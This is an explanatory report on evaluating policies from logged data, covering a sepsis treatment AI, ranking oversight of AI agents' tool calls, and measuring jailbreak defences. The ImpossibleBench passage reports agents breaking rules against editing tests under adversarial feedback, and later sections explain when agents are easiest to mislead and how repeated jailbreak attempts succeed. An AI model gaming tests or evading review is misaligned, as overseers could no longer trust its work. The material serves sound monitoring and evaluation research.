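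They also defended the rule as close to practice, because in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had. A patient in one of those states whose treatment matches the rule has their weight multiplied by about 20 or more at that step alone.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the ranking of the rules depended on the estimator. One method, which used a model of patients' outcomes to reduce noise, put the learned rule slightly ahead of the doctors. Under a second method, which didn't use the model, the learned rule lost its advantage and never treating anyone ranked first. The ranges overlapped so much under both methods that neither ranking is reliable. The model also overestimated how well the learned rule would do. It gave the rule about 70 points, but with the discount applied to later outcomes,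 a score of 50 would already have meant that no patient died.

They also tested the argument that a treatment rule is good if fewer patients die when their doses match it. They plotted the death rate against the gap between the actual and recommended doses and got a U shape, with the fewest deaths where the two agreed. Replacing the recommended doses with random doses or no treatment gave much the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were far from them were those on large doses, who were already the sickest.

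Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence, partly because their model differed from the original. It used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient's course under a different model is little evidence about the AI Clinician, which they added was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

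### What the records leave out

To test how much the rule depends on how patients are grouped, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and learned a rule, then repeated this four times from different random starting points. The new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. In their own check, Komorowski and colleagues kept their rule fixed but estimated the doctors' habits with 500 different sets of states. The rule came out ahead of the doctors, with no overlap between the 95% bounds, in 66.4% of those sets.

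Four-hour steps can also be too long. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, so a patient's pressure can collapse and recover within a single step, and the average for that step may look normal. Jeter and colleagues point out that a computer could then learn that patients with normal blood pressure need vasopressors.

Coding hospital records in more detail can't recover information that nobody recorded. Doctors stop vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when they and the family decide to keep a dying patient comfortable. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that records often don't label which reason applied, and that the share of intensive care deaths that follow a withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84% across studies. The AI Clinician's team tried to exclude the dying patients by leaving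 out anyone whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within 24 hours of that point. This would also leave out patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too soon.

### What later studies found

Off-policy evaluation has improved since 2018, but it still gives different answers for the same rules. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) applied two estimators to the Boston records, one of which allows for treatment decisions that the records don't show. The outcome was an organ-failure score, where lower is better:

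| Rule | Standard estimator (95% interval) | Allowing for hidden decisions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Never give fluids | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

Both rankings put the rule "always give fluids" first, but its lead is 0.9 points in one and 6.5 points in the other. Only the larger lead would persuade anyone to act on it.

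*EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis treatments on simulated patients, says that neither weighting nor simulation is enough alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) treats agreement as a diagnostic that doesn't justify the assumptions the methods share. Zhao's more cautious view is better supported, because weighting and a simulator built from the same records will both be wrong in the same direction if those records omit why doctors stopped a drug.

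Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and called for a reassessment of the field. They criticized inconsistent measures of success, differing problem setups, and missing comparisons with simple rules.

Tests on patients have lagged far behind. Zhao's review, which covers the literature through 2025, describes healthcare as having many learned policies but little evidence about using them. A follow-up to the AI Clinician, registered as *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), planned to run the system live in intensive care with 64 participants. According to MedPath, a directory of trials, the study asked clinicians whether the suggested doses seemed right and whether they would intervene if a machine administered them. Their answers can show what doctors think of the rule, but not whether patients would live longer under it.

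A later rule, learned from hospital records in the OVISS study, will get something closer to a proper test. It covers when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual first one. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the rule added vasopressin at a typical first-drug dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37. The study estimated that starting earlier would save lives. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the estimated benefit was larger than randomised trials of such drugs would suggest. When those trials were pooled, the estimated risk of death with the drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

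The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a trial comparing early and late starts in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between adding vasopressin at a dose threshold of 0.1 and at one of 0.4, in random order, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial doesn't test the learned rule itself, which uses more information than the dose, but it can show whether starting earlier is better, as the records suggested. That might be enough for a developer that only has to choose between two thresholds.

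### Ranking monitoring policies from logs

Suppose a chatbot developer has ten days of logs from 10,000 accounts and wants to know whether its monitoring is better than never stepping in. Staff always leave the 9,000 harmless-looking accounts alone, and 1% of them go on to serious misuse. The other 1,000 look suspicious. Each day staff leave half of these alone, effectively at random, and 20% of the 1,000 go on to serious misuse. If staff never stepped in, 40% would. The current policy therefore leads to serious misuse in 2.9% of all accounts, and never stepping in would lead to it in 4.9%.

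To estimate the second figure from the logs, the developer needs suspicious accounts that staff left alone for all ten days. It can expect about one, since 1,000/2¹⁰ is roughly 1, and that account has to represent all the others. About 68% of the time, the logs will contain no such account that went on to commit misuse. The estimate is then 1% or less and doing nothing ranks first, even though the example has no confounding.

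A developer can often fix this by collecting more data, which is harder for a hospital. Logs from a million accounts would contain about 98 suspicious ones that staff never touched, enough to get the ranking right almost every time. But the number of accounts needed doubles with every extra day, and over 30 days staff would leave only one suspicious account in a billion untouched. If the log records harm day by day, the developer can weight each day's harm using only the decisions up to that day, so the early days still provide usable data.

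More data won't help a developer account for reasons that nobody logged. Staff might stop watching an account because they have cleared it or because they have passed it to the police, and the log may show only that they stopped. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a sepsis alarm's alerts within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to help. A developer that compared flagged accounts by how quickly staff dealt with them would have the same problem, unless it randomised some of the decisions, as it can with an AI agent's actions.

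Before trusting a ranking of policies based on logs, the developer should calculate the effective sample size for each policy and include doing nothing and acting at random as policies in the ranking. If doing nothing ranks above the current policy, monitoring may be useless, but it is more likely that the comparison is flawed.

The developer can also limit itself to small changes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. If the developer asks only whether staff should step in on the first day, and leaves the later days to current practice, about 500 of the 1,000 suspicious accounts match each option. But the answer holds only while staff keep to current practice on the later days. If the developer changes what they do on the second day, the better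 choice on the first may change too, as it did with A and B.

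## Reviewing an AI agent's actions: randomising inside the task

The sepsis researchers couldn't tell from hospital records why doctors had chosen each dose. A developer supervising an AI agent can avoid this problem by making some of its own decisions at random. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a customer's order, checking the shop's rules and issuing a refund. At each step it proposes a tool call, which is a command to other software. The developer can let the call run, or have a person or another model review it first. Reviewing every call is slow and expensive, so the developer has to decide which kinds to review.

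In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomised reviews at every eligible step of an agent's task. Their main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests for a simulated shop. The agent ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, and another model played the customer. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software froze the proposal and either ran it or sent it for review, with equal probability. The reviewer, a stronger model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. It saw the shop's rules and the conversation but couldn't search the database. At the end of each task, the benchmark recorded success or failure.

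Statisticians call this design a micro-randomised trial, and health researchers use it to test phone apps. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes one in a psychotherapy class, where software picked one of four follow-up activities at random after each practice session. Such trials usually measure an immediate outcome. Sawarni and colleagues instead measured whether the whole task succeeded, which also depends on all later steps and reviews.

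The coin gives every call a known chance of review, so there is no unmeasured confounding and positivity holds. One set of runs also provides evidence about many kinds of call, whereas a trial that flipped one coin per task could only compare reviewing every call with reviewing none.

### Three effects of the same review

A blip effect is how much intervening at one decision point changes the final outcome, given a stated rule for what to do at all later points. Suppose every task has two steps, where the agent first looks up an order and then changes it.

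| Calls reviewed | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Lookup only | 60% |
| Change only | 62% |
| Both | 64% |

The two reviews overlap, because a reviewer who checks the change often notices that the agent looked up the wrong order. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities, which in this example are:

| Effect on success, points | Lookup | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Blip, later reviews random | 6 | 8 |
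| Blip, no later reviews | 10 | 8 |
| Gain of the whole review policy | 10 | 12 |

If later reviews are random, half of all tasks get a review of the change. Reviewing the lookup then raises the success rate from 56% (the average of 50% and 62%) to 62% (the average of 60% and 64%). If the change is not reviewed, reviewing the lookup raises the rate from 50% to 60%. No step follows the change, so its two blips are equal.

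The policy gain compares reviewing every call of one kind, and no others, with never reviewing anything. For changes, the policy gain is 12 points and the blip is 8. The blip is smaller because it averages over the randomised runs, and in half of those a reviewer had already checked the lookup, which left less for the review of the change to fix.

Lookups rank above changes by the blip with no later reviews, but below them by the policy gain. A developer that can review only one kind of call loses 2 points if it chooses by the blip.

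How often the agent uses each tool can also change the ranking, because a blip is an average per call and a policy gain is an average per task. If a tool has a blip of 7 points and the agent uses it once in 20 tasks, a policy of reviewing it adds about 0.35 points per task. For a tool with a blip of 2 points that the agent uses once in every task, the policy adds about 2 points per task. The policy gain is the better guide for choosing one policy when reviews take little time, but the blip is more useful when reviewers' time is scarce.

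*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate agents, recommends a rule from clinical trials that would make such differences visible. The rule requires every estimand to specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, how to handle events that interrupt treatment, and the summary, such as an average. Here the outcome is always the same, but the blips and the policy gain differ in population (calls or tasks) and treatment (what happens at the other steps).

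### What the coin flips show on their own

To estimate the blip with later reviews random, the developer only needs to compare reviewed calls with unreviewed ones of the same kind. Later reviews were random in both groups, so the difference in success rates estimates this blip.

Sawarni and colleagues reduced the noise in this comparison with augmented inverse probability weighting. They split the runs into five parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other four to predict the chance of success, given what had happened so far and whether the current call got a review. Let *m*₁ be the prediction with a review, *m*₀ the prediction without one, and *Y* the actual outcome. Each call then gets a score:

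*D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2(*Y* − *m*₁) if it got a review,

*D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀ − 2(*Y* − *m*₀) if it did not.

The estimated blip for each kind of call is the average score over all calls of that kind. The 2 comes from dividing by the probability, which is one half, as in ordinary inverse probability weighting.

A poor prediction model doesn't bias the result. Suppose it predicts 60% success with a review and 55% without, when the true rates are 70% and 55%. Scores for reviewed calls average 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 points, and scores for the rest average 5. The overall average is 15 points, the true effect, even though the model predicted 5. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise. All the calls in a run share one outcome, so the team treated runs, rather than calls, as independent when calculating the confidence intervals.

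The other two quantities concern runs that are very rare in the data. If ten calls follow the one in question, only about two of 2,280 runs would have no later review, too few to represent the rest, as with the sepsis patients.

### Subtracting the later reviews

A structural nested mean model gets around this by using all the runs. It is a formula for the blip at each point in a task, given the history up to then:

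*b*(*h*) = β₁*f*₁(*h*) + β₂*f*₂(*h*) + …

Here *h* is the history, each *f* is a recorded feature of it, and the βs are the numbers to estimate. The retail experiment used 24 features, including which of 16 tools the agent was proposing to use, whether an earlier call had returned an error and whether an earlier review had changed a proposal. The team fitted separate βs for each of four phases of the task, starting with the phase before the agent had identified the customer. The formula describes only the effect of a review, so it doesn't have to account for why some tasks are harder than others.

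G-estimation finds the βs by working backwards. In the two-step example it goes as follows:

1. The coin flips at the last step show the effect of reviewing the change. It is 4 points if the lookup got a review (from 60% to 64%) and 12 if it did not (from 50% to 62%).
2. The analyst subtracts that effect from the outcome of every run in which the change got a review. The averages become 64 − 4 = 60 and 62 − 12 = 50, as if nobody had reviewed any changes.
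3. The analyst compares these corrected outcomes between reviewed and unreviewed lookups. The difference is 60 − 50 = 10 points, the blip with no later reviews.

With more steps, the general form of the corrected outcome is

*Y* − Σ (*A* − π)*b*(*h*),

summed over all later calls, where *A* is 1 if the call got a review and π is 1 if the rule under study would have given it one. The correction takes away the effect of any review the rule would have skipped and adds the effect of any review the rule would have made. *Generalized G-estimation and Model Selection* (2017) describes g-estimation for medical treatments in the same terms.

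The analyst also removes the effect of the current review from the outcome. The βs are right when the coin flip no longer predicts what is left. A coin flip can't be related to how the task would have gone without the review, so any remaining relationship means the analyst has removed too much or too little. Calls in the same phase share βs, and the analyst solves for them together.

To estimate the value of a whole policy, Sawarni and colleagues apply the correction to every call in a run, including the first, and average over all runs. In the example, the correction lowers the success rate for runs with both reviews from 64 to 60 and then to 50, the success rate with no reviews. The policy gain is the policy's value minus the value of never reviewing. Each policy needs its own βs because a blip depends on what follows it. The team adapted this procedure from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning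 for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020).

Both quantities depend on the formula for the blip. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) says that this formula must accurately describe how the effect varies with the history. Suppose the analyst in the example forgets that reviewing a change is worth less after a reviewed lookup, and uses the average effect of 8 points for every change. The corrected outcomes then average 58 and 52. The estimated blip for lookups with no later reviews is 6 points instead of 10, so lookups wrongly rank below changes. The estimated policy gains are 6 and 8 instead of 10 and 12, and are in the right order only because both happen to be 4 points too low.

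This mistake is hard to detect because the faulty formula gives exactly the right blips when later reviews are random. Comparing its results with the estimates that rely only on the coin flips therefore wouldn't reveal the mistake. Sawarni and colleagues found that their two estimates of the blip with random later reviews were almost identical, and they rightly warn that this agreement doesn't show that the formula is correct for other rules.

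### Nine review policies for a shop

The retail experiment consisted of 2,280 runs, ten for each of 228 tasks. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, the estimated effect of reviewing a call was positive both for calls that only read the database and for calls that changed it. Among the changes, the 95% intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and for swapping items, but included zero for changing the payment method. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, the average effect of reviewing a read was close to zero, though it was positive for reads of the customer's account details.

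Sawarni and colleagues then used the 2,280 GPT-5 nano runs to estimate the gains of nine policies, each of which reviewed only one kind of call. To check these estimates, they also ran each policy directly 456 times. All nine estimated gains were positive under both methods. The two 95% intervals overlapped for every policy, and for eight of the nine, the direct estimate lay inside the interval calculated from the 2,280 runs.

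This is good evidence that the model estimates the size of the gains roughly correctly. The model also needs fewer runs than testing each policy directly. Direct testing of the nine policies took 4,104 runs, not counting any runs for never reviewing. A tenth policy would need another 456 direct runs, but the model could evaluate it using existing runs.

But a developer choosing between the policies needs to know their order, and overlapping intervals provide little information about it. Suppose the model estimates gains of 8 points for policy A and 6 for policy B, while the direct runs give 5 and 7. With margins of 5 points either way, the two intervals for each policy overlap, but the methods rank the policies in opposite orders. If all nine policies had the same true gain of 8 points, the team would probably have seen similar agreement, even though the order under each method would have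 been due to chance. Conversely, a large bias shared by all nine estimates would make the model fail the overlap test without changing the order.

Sawarni and colleagues present the gains in a chart but don't report a rank correlation or discuss whether the two methods order the policies the same way. Even the direct runs cannot reliably rank policies with similar success rates. With a success rate near 50%, an estimate from 456 runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the estimated difference between two policies has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If one policy is truly 3 points better than another, the direct runs will rank them in the wrong order about 18% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 5,000 runs of each policy.

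Other agent benchmarks are noisy too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. When they scored an agent on one run per task, its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

A better test of the ranking would start by estimating the difference between two policies' gains. Both gains are calculated by subtracting the same estimated value of never reviewing, so an error in that value cancels. The team already computes each run's contribution to every gain, so it could subtract one policy's contributions from another's to get an interval for the difference. The team could also use fresh direct runs to measure how far the model's top-ranked policy falls short of the best of the other eight, which is the regret from trusting the model.

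### One tool within a category

ToolSandbox is a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone and gets partial credit for tasks it doesn't complete. Sawarni and colleagues again used GPT-5 nano with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, and collected 3,096 runs. They estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls, ranging from broad categories to single tools.

In the category "time and calculations", a review added an estimated 1.8 points to the score, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in the category, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the estimate was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Both estimates measure the effect of a single review when later reviews are assigned at random, so they don't depend on the formula. A developer that looked only at the category might have decided not to review any of these calls.

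But the developer would have found the timestamp tool by searching a long list. If reviews had no effect on any of the 49 groups, about one group would still have an interval entirely above zero by chance. The study's intervals don't correct for this, as the team says. A simple correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −2.7 to 16.5. That correction is too strict when groups overlap, but the evidence for this tool is clearly weaker than the uncorrected interval suggests.

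The estimate is also probably too high, as the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be. If the true effects of reviewing different tools in the category are spread around 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best guess for the timestamp tool is about 3.4 points, half the published estimate. It may still make sense to review that tool first, but a developer shouldn't plan its budget around an effect of 6.9 points.

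Rarely used tools make the ranking by estimated effect worse, since noise alone tends to put them at the top or bottom. GPT-5 nano seldom used the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, and the intervals for its blips ran from large losses to large gains. Claude Haiku 5.5 never used it. Before ranking the estimates, a developer could pull each one towards the average for its category, moving the noisiest furthest. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using their estimates to choose candidates for a separate trial with comparisons fixed in advance.

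### When an agent is easiest to lead astray

The third experiment tested an intervention that was meant to do harm. ImpossibleBench gives an agent coding problems, some with contradictory tests that no honest solution can pass. The agent, powered by Qwen3.5 Flash, was told not to edit the tests. It could take up to six actions, each time either submitting code or reporting that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed submissions, the software added either a neutral note or adversarial feedback that encouraged the agent to break the rules. The outcome was whether the benchmark detected a violation by the end of the run. The analysis covered 1,218 runs.

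| Situation when the feedback arrived | Increase in violations, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt just failed | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| One attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

A developer could use such a table to decide when to watch an agent most closely. The order by tests passed is fairly well supported. Assuming the two estimates are independent, their difference is 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1.4 to 9.4. The difference by attempts left is 6.1 points, but its interval runs from about −1.0 to 13.2, so that order could be due to chance.

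The coin flips also don't show that running out of attempts makes an agent easier to mislead. A run reaches the last attempt only if the agent has failed five times without reporting a problem or breaking a rule, and contradictory tests are probably more common among such runs. In addition, an agent that got a neutral note after its first failure often got adversarial feedback later, which makes the first note look less important. Neither point matters much for deciding when to watch, but both would matter if the developer planned to reduce violations by giving the agent more attempts.

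This experiment also has the clearest example of a blip that can't substitute for a policy gain. One of the groups consists of moments when the agent has already received adversarial feedback. Giving more of it at those moments may have an effect, but a policy of giving it only then would never give the first feedback, so its gain is zero by definition.

### A stronger reviewer and a weaker agent

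GPT-6 Luna reviewed calls with high reasoning effort, while in the retail test GPT-5 nano proposed them with minimal effort. Part of the benefit may come from having a better model write some of the calls. A company that deploys its best model as an agent has no better model to review it. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are small and that frontier models may find these benchmarks easy, and leave open whether the effects shrink as agents improve. The near-zero effect on Claude Haiku 5.5's reads suggests that a ranking found with one agent may not hold for the next.

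A review can also spoil a task that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) puts this in a formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without an intervention, *r* the chance that intervening rescues such a run, and *d* the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. Intervening helps on average when *pr* is larger than (1 − *p*)*d*, which means when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

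With *r* = 20% and *d* = 10%, the threshold is a failure rate of one third. Interventions raise the success rate of an agent that fails 60% of the time by 8 percentage points, but lower that of an agent that fails 20% of the time by 4. In the experiments, interventions lowered success rates by 0 to 26 points on benchmarks where agents usually succeeded, and raised them by 2.8 points on one where agents usually failed.

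The model that triggered those interventions predicted failure well. According to a summary under the paper's other title, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, it scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 means that every failing run gets a higher risk score than every successful one. As with risk-based targeting of student aid reminders, predicting which cases would go badly did not show which ones an intervention would help.

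A reviewer needn't always be a stronger model than the agent. *SABER* (2025) pairs an agent with a helper model of the same size and family, and concentrates its checks on steps that change something, such as editing an order. Success improved by 10.8% on a corrected version of the retail benchmark. But the helper also prompted the agent to reflect and tidied up the conversation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of checking. It also doesn't show that checks should be limited to steps that make changes, since reviewing some read-only steps helped too in the retail experiment with GPT-5 nano.

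### Randomising once per session

Arena, which ranks AI models by how they perform for real users, also randomises. Its Agent Arena picks an agent's components at random at the start of each session, though so far it has varied only the main model. Arena then estimates how much each choice improves the outcome compared with a random choice, a method it calls causal tracing. The ranking averages five signals, which at launch in June 2026 included whether users marked a task as a success and how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command.

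Randomising once per session can show which model works best overall, and could also compare two filters. It needs no formula for blips, because the choice stays fixed for the whole session. But it can't show at which step a review would help.

Random assignment also keeps a comparison fair only if the analyst keeps all the sessions. Agent Arena's original score for recovering from failed commands counted only sessions in which a command had failed. The models' behaviour determined which sessions counted, so the groups were no longer comparable. Suppose model A has a failure in 10% of its sessions and recovers from half of them, while model B has one in 40% and recovers from 80%. A score of this kind ranks B higher, although 8% of B's sessions contain an unfixed failure, compared with 5% of A's.

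Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that Arena replaced this score in October with the number of failures per command, and that many models shifted as a result. In September, Arena had made a similar change to a score that measured only how well models responded to users' corrections, and so gave models no credit for needing fewer corrections. A developer could make the same mistake by judging reviews only on the calls that the reviewer changed.

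### Errors that coin flips don't remove

Grading errors can also affect reviewed and unreviewed runs differently. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a general-purpose agent that appeared to trail a specialised one by 13 points on some customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, and the benchmark recorded those runs as failures. Grading them properly closed the gap. Similarly, a reviewer that asks customers extra questions might cause more conversations to end without being graded, which would make reviews look worse than they are even with a fair coin. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the software graded, and a developer could compare that share with and without reviews.

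Simulated customers are another source of error. *UserArena* (2026) compared two versions of a shopping service with real users and with several user simulators. With many of the simulators, the difference between the versions was only 2% to 30% as large as with real users. If a simulator shrinks the effect of every review policy by the same proportion, the policies still rank in the same order, but a test with one pair of versions can't show whether the shrinkage is that uniform.

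Experimenting on real customers would avoid the need for a simulator but leave half of the agent's proposals unreviewed, including some that could do serious damage. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a check on agents' actions that allows an experiment only when the action is reversible and cheap. A developer could apply the same rule by randomising reviews of lookups and reviewing every deletion. Positivity would then fail for deletions, so the developer couldn't rank a policy of leaving them unreviewed. For some moderately risky calls, the developer could instead review a random 90%. The estimates remain valid as long as the software records the probabilities, but each unreviewed call has to count as ten, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many calls to get the same precision as reviewing a random half.

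## Comparing jailbreak defences by attack success rate

A benchmark can make the better agent look worse if it leaves some of an agent's conversations ungraded. Tests of jailbreak defences have a similar weakness, because they rely on a judge to decide whether each attack worked. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, and a defence is any measure meant to stop it. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that the judge counts as achieved. A lower rate is supposed to mean a better defence.

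Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity behind it, which might not happen if a trial recorded deaths more carefully in one group than in the other.

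### Counting the same thing

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. Testers often try each goal several times and count it as achieved if any attempt works. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate after *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*,

so testers can raise the rate simply by trying more often.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The testers had generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and graded the most promising one, but had generated only one response with the second. If each response has just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these figures which method is stronger.

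The team then sent 160 unmodified requests from another published evaluation to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, 50 times each. At a setting that made responses very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. That evaluation reported 88% for its best jailbreak, though with a different judge.

Testing every defence with the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but the ranking can still depend on that number. This can happen when a fine-tune leaves a 1% chance of success per attempt on every goal, while a filter always stops 97 of 100 goals and never stops the other three.

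| Attempts per goal | Fine-tune | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |

The fine-tune works better than the filter against people who try once, but worse against people who keep trying. Neither ranking is biased, because the success rate after one attempt and the success rate after 100 attempts are different estimands. The developer has to decide which kind of user it is worried about, or report the rates for several numbers of attempts.

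In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many responses each could use per goal. On Vicuna, another small open model, the first method scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and the second scored 32% with one. When each could use up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also altered how the first method searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

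The team also sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to the strictest of three judges. A defence tested with one response per request could therefore look much safer than it would be against someone who repeats the request.

A fair comparison also requires test requests that are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that a published benchmark listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. Harmless requests in a test favour defences that block too much. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are harmless. Filter A stops 60 of the 70 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, while filter B stops 50 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless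 ones. The measured attack success rate is 40% for A and 25% for B. Among the harmful requests alone, it is 14% for A and 29% for B, so the test ranks the worse filter first.

### How judge errors change the rate

Even with suitable goals and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can be wrong. Take the simplest case, with one response per goal. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If α is the true attack success rate, the judge sees harmful responses in a share α of cases and harmless ones in the remaining 1 − α. The expected measured rate is therefore

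true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α).

Rearranged, this is

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × α.

If a judge has the same two error rates under every defence and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the measured attack success rate rises linearly with the true rate, so the judge will rank the defences correctly on average. But its errors shrink the measured gap between defences, so the developer needs more data to detect it. For example, a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones turns a true gap of 4 percentage points into 3.2.

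The ranking of two defences can change when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose attacks truly succeed 10% of the time under defence A and 6% under defence B, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses under both.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 6% |
| Measured, with false positive rates of 2% for A and 10% for B | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Measured, with a false positive rate of 10% for both | 18.0% | 14.8% |

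When the judge's false positive rates on the two defences differ, B looks worse than A although it is better. The judge adds 0.8 points to A's attack success rate and 8.8 to B's. This differential bias of 8 points exceeds B's true lead of 4, so the order condition fails. Raising the judge's false positive rate on A to 10% restores the right order, even though it makes the judge less accurate. If the rate on A stays at 2%, the order reverses once the rate on B exceeds 5.7%.

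False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because nearly all responses are then harmless. At B's true rate of 6%, a one-percentage-point increase in the false positive rate raises the measured rate by 0.94 points, while the same increase in the true positive rate raises it by only 0.06. False positives account for 9.4 of the 14.8 points in B's measured rate. If B's true rate were 1%, they would account for 9.9 of 10.8.

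A false positive rate of 10% is realistic. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports a judge that wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless responses and missed 14.8% of violations in a sample of 279 human-labelled responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets, and the best of them had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Another judge classified 85.5% of responses correctly on a dataset where 73 of 330 were real successes, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not successes.

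A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a comparison is fair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

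Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives on the measured success rate. Suppose a defence never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, and testers count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any of 50 attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, the measured success rate will be 64%. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would be 22%. Two perfect defences could therefore appear 42 percentage points apart because the judge wrongly flags one slightly more often than the other.

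### How much the choice of judge matters

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three models and scored the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. A language model used a published rubric to score whether each response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

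One attack method had a success rate of 96.0% by the keyword check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. It ranked first of the eight methods by the keyword check and the classifier, and last by the rubric. The team read 50 of the final responses that this method got from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

The order of the models is closer to what a developer comparing defences needs to know, and it held up better. These are the average success rates over the eight methods:

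| Model | Keyword check | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |

The models ranked in the same order under all three judges, even though Vicuna's attack success rate ranged from 28% to 87% depending on the judge. But most of the gaps between models are large, and two defences for the same model may be much closer together. The team also ran the full experiment only once, so the 3-point gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 under the classifier could be noise.

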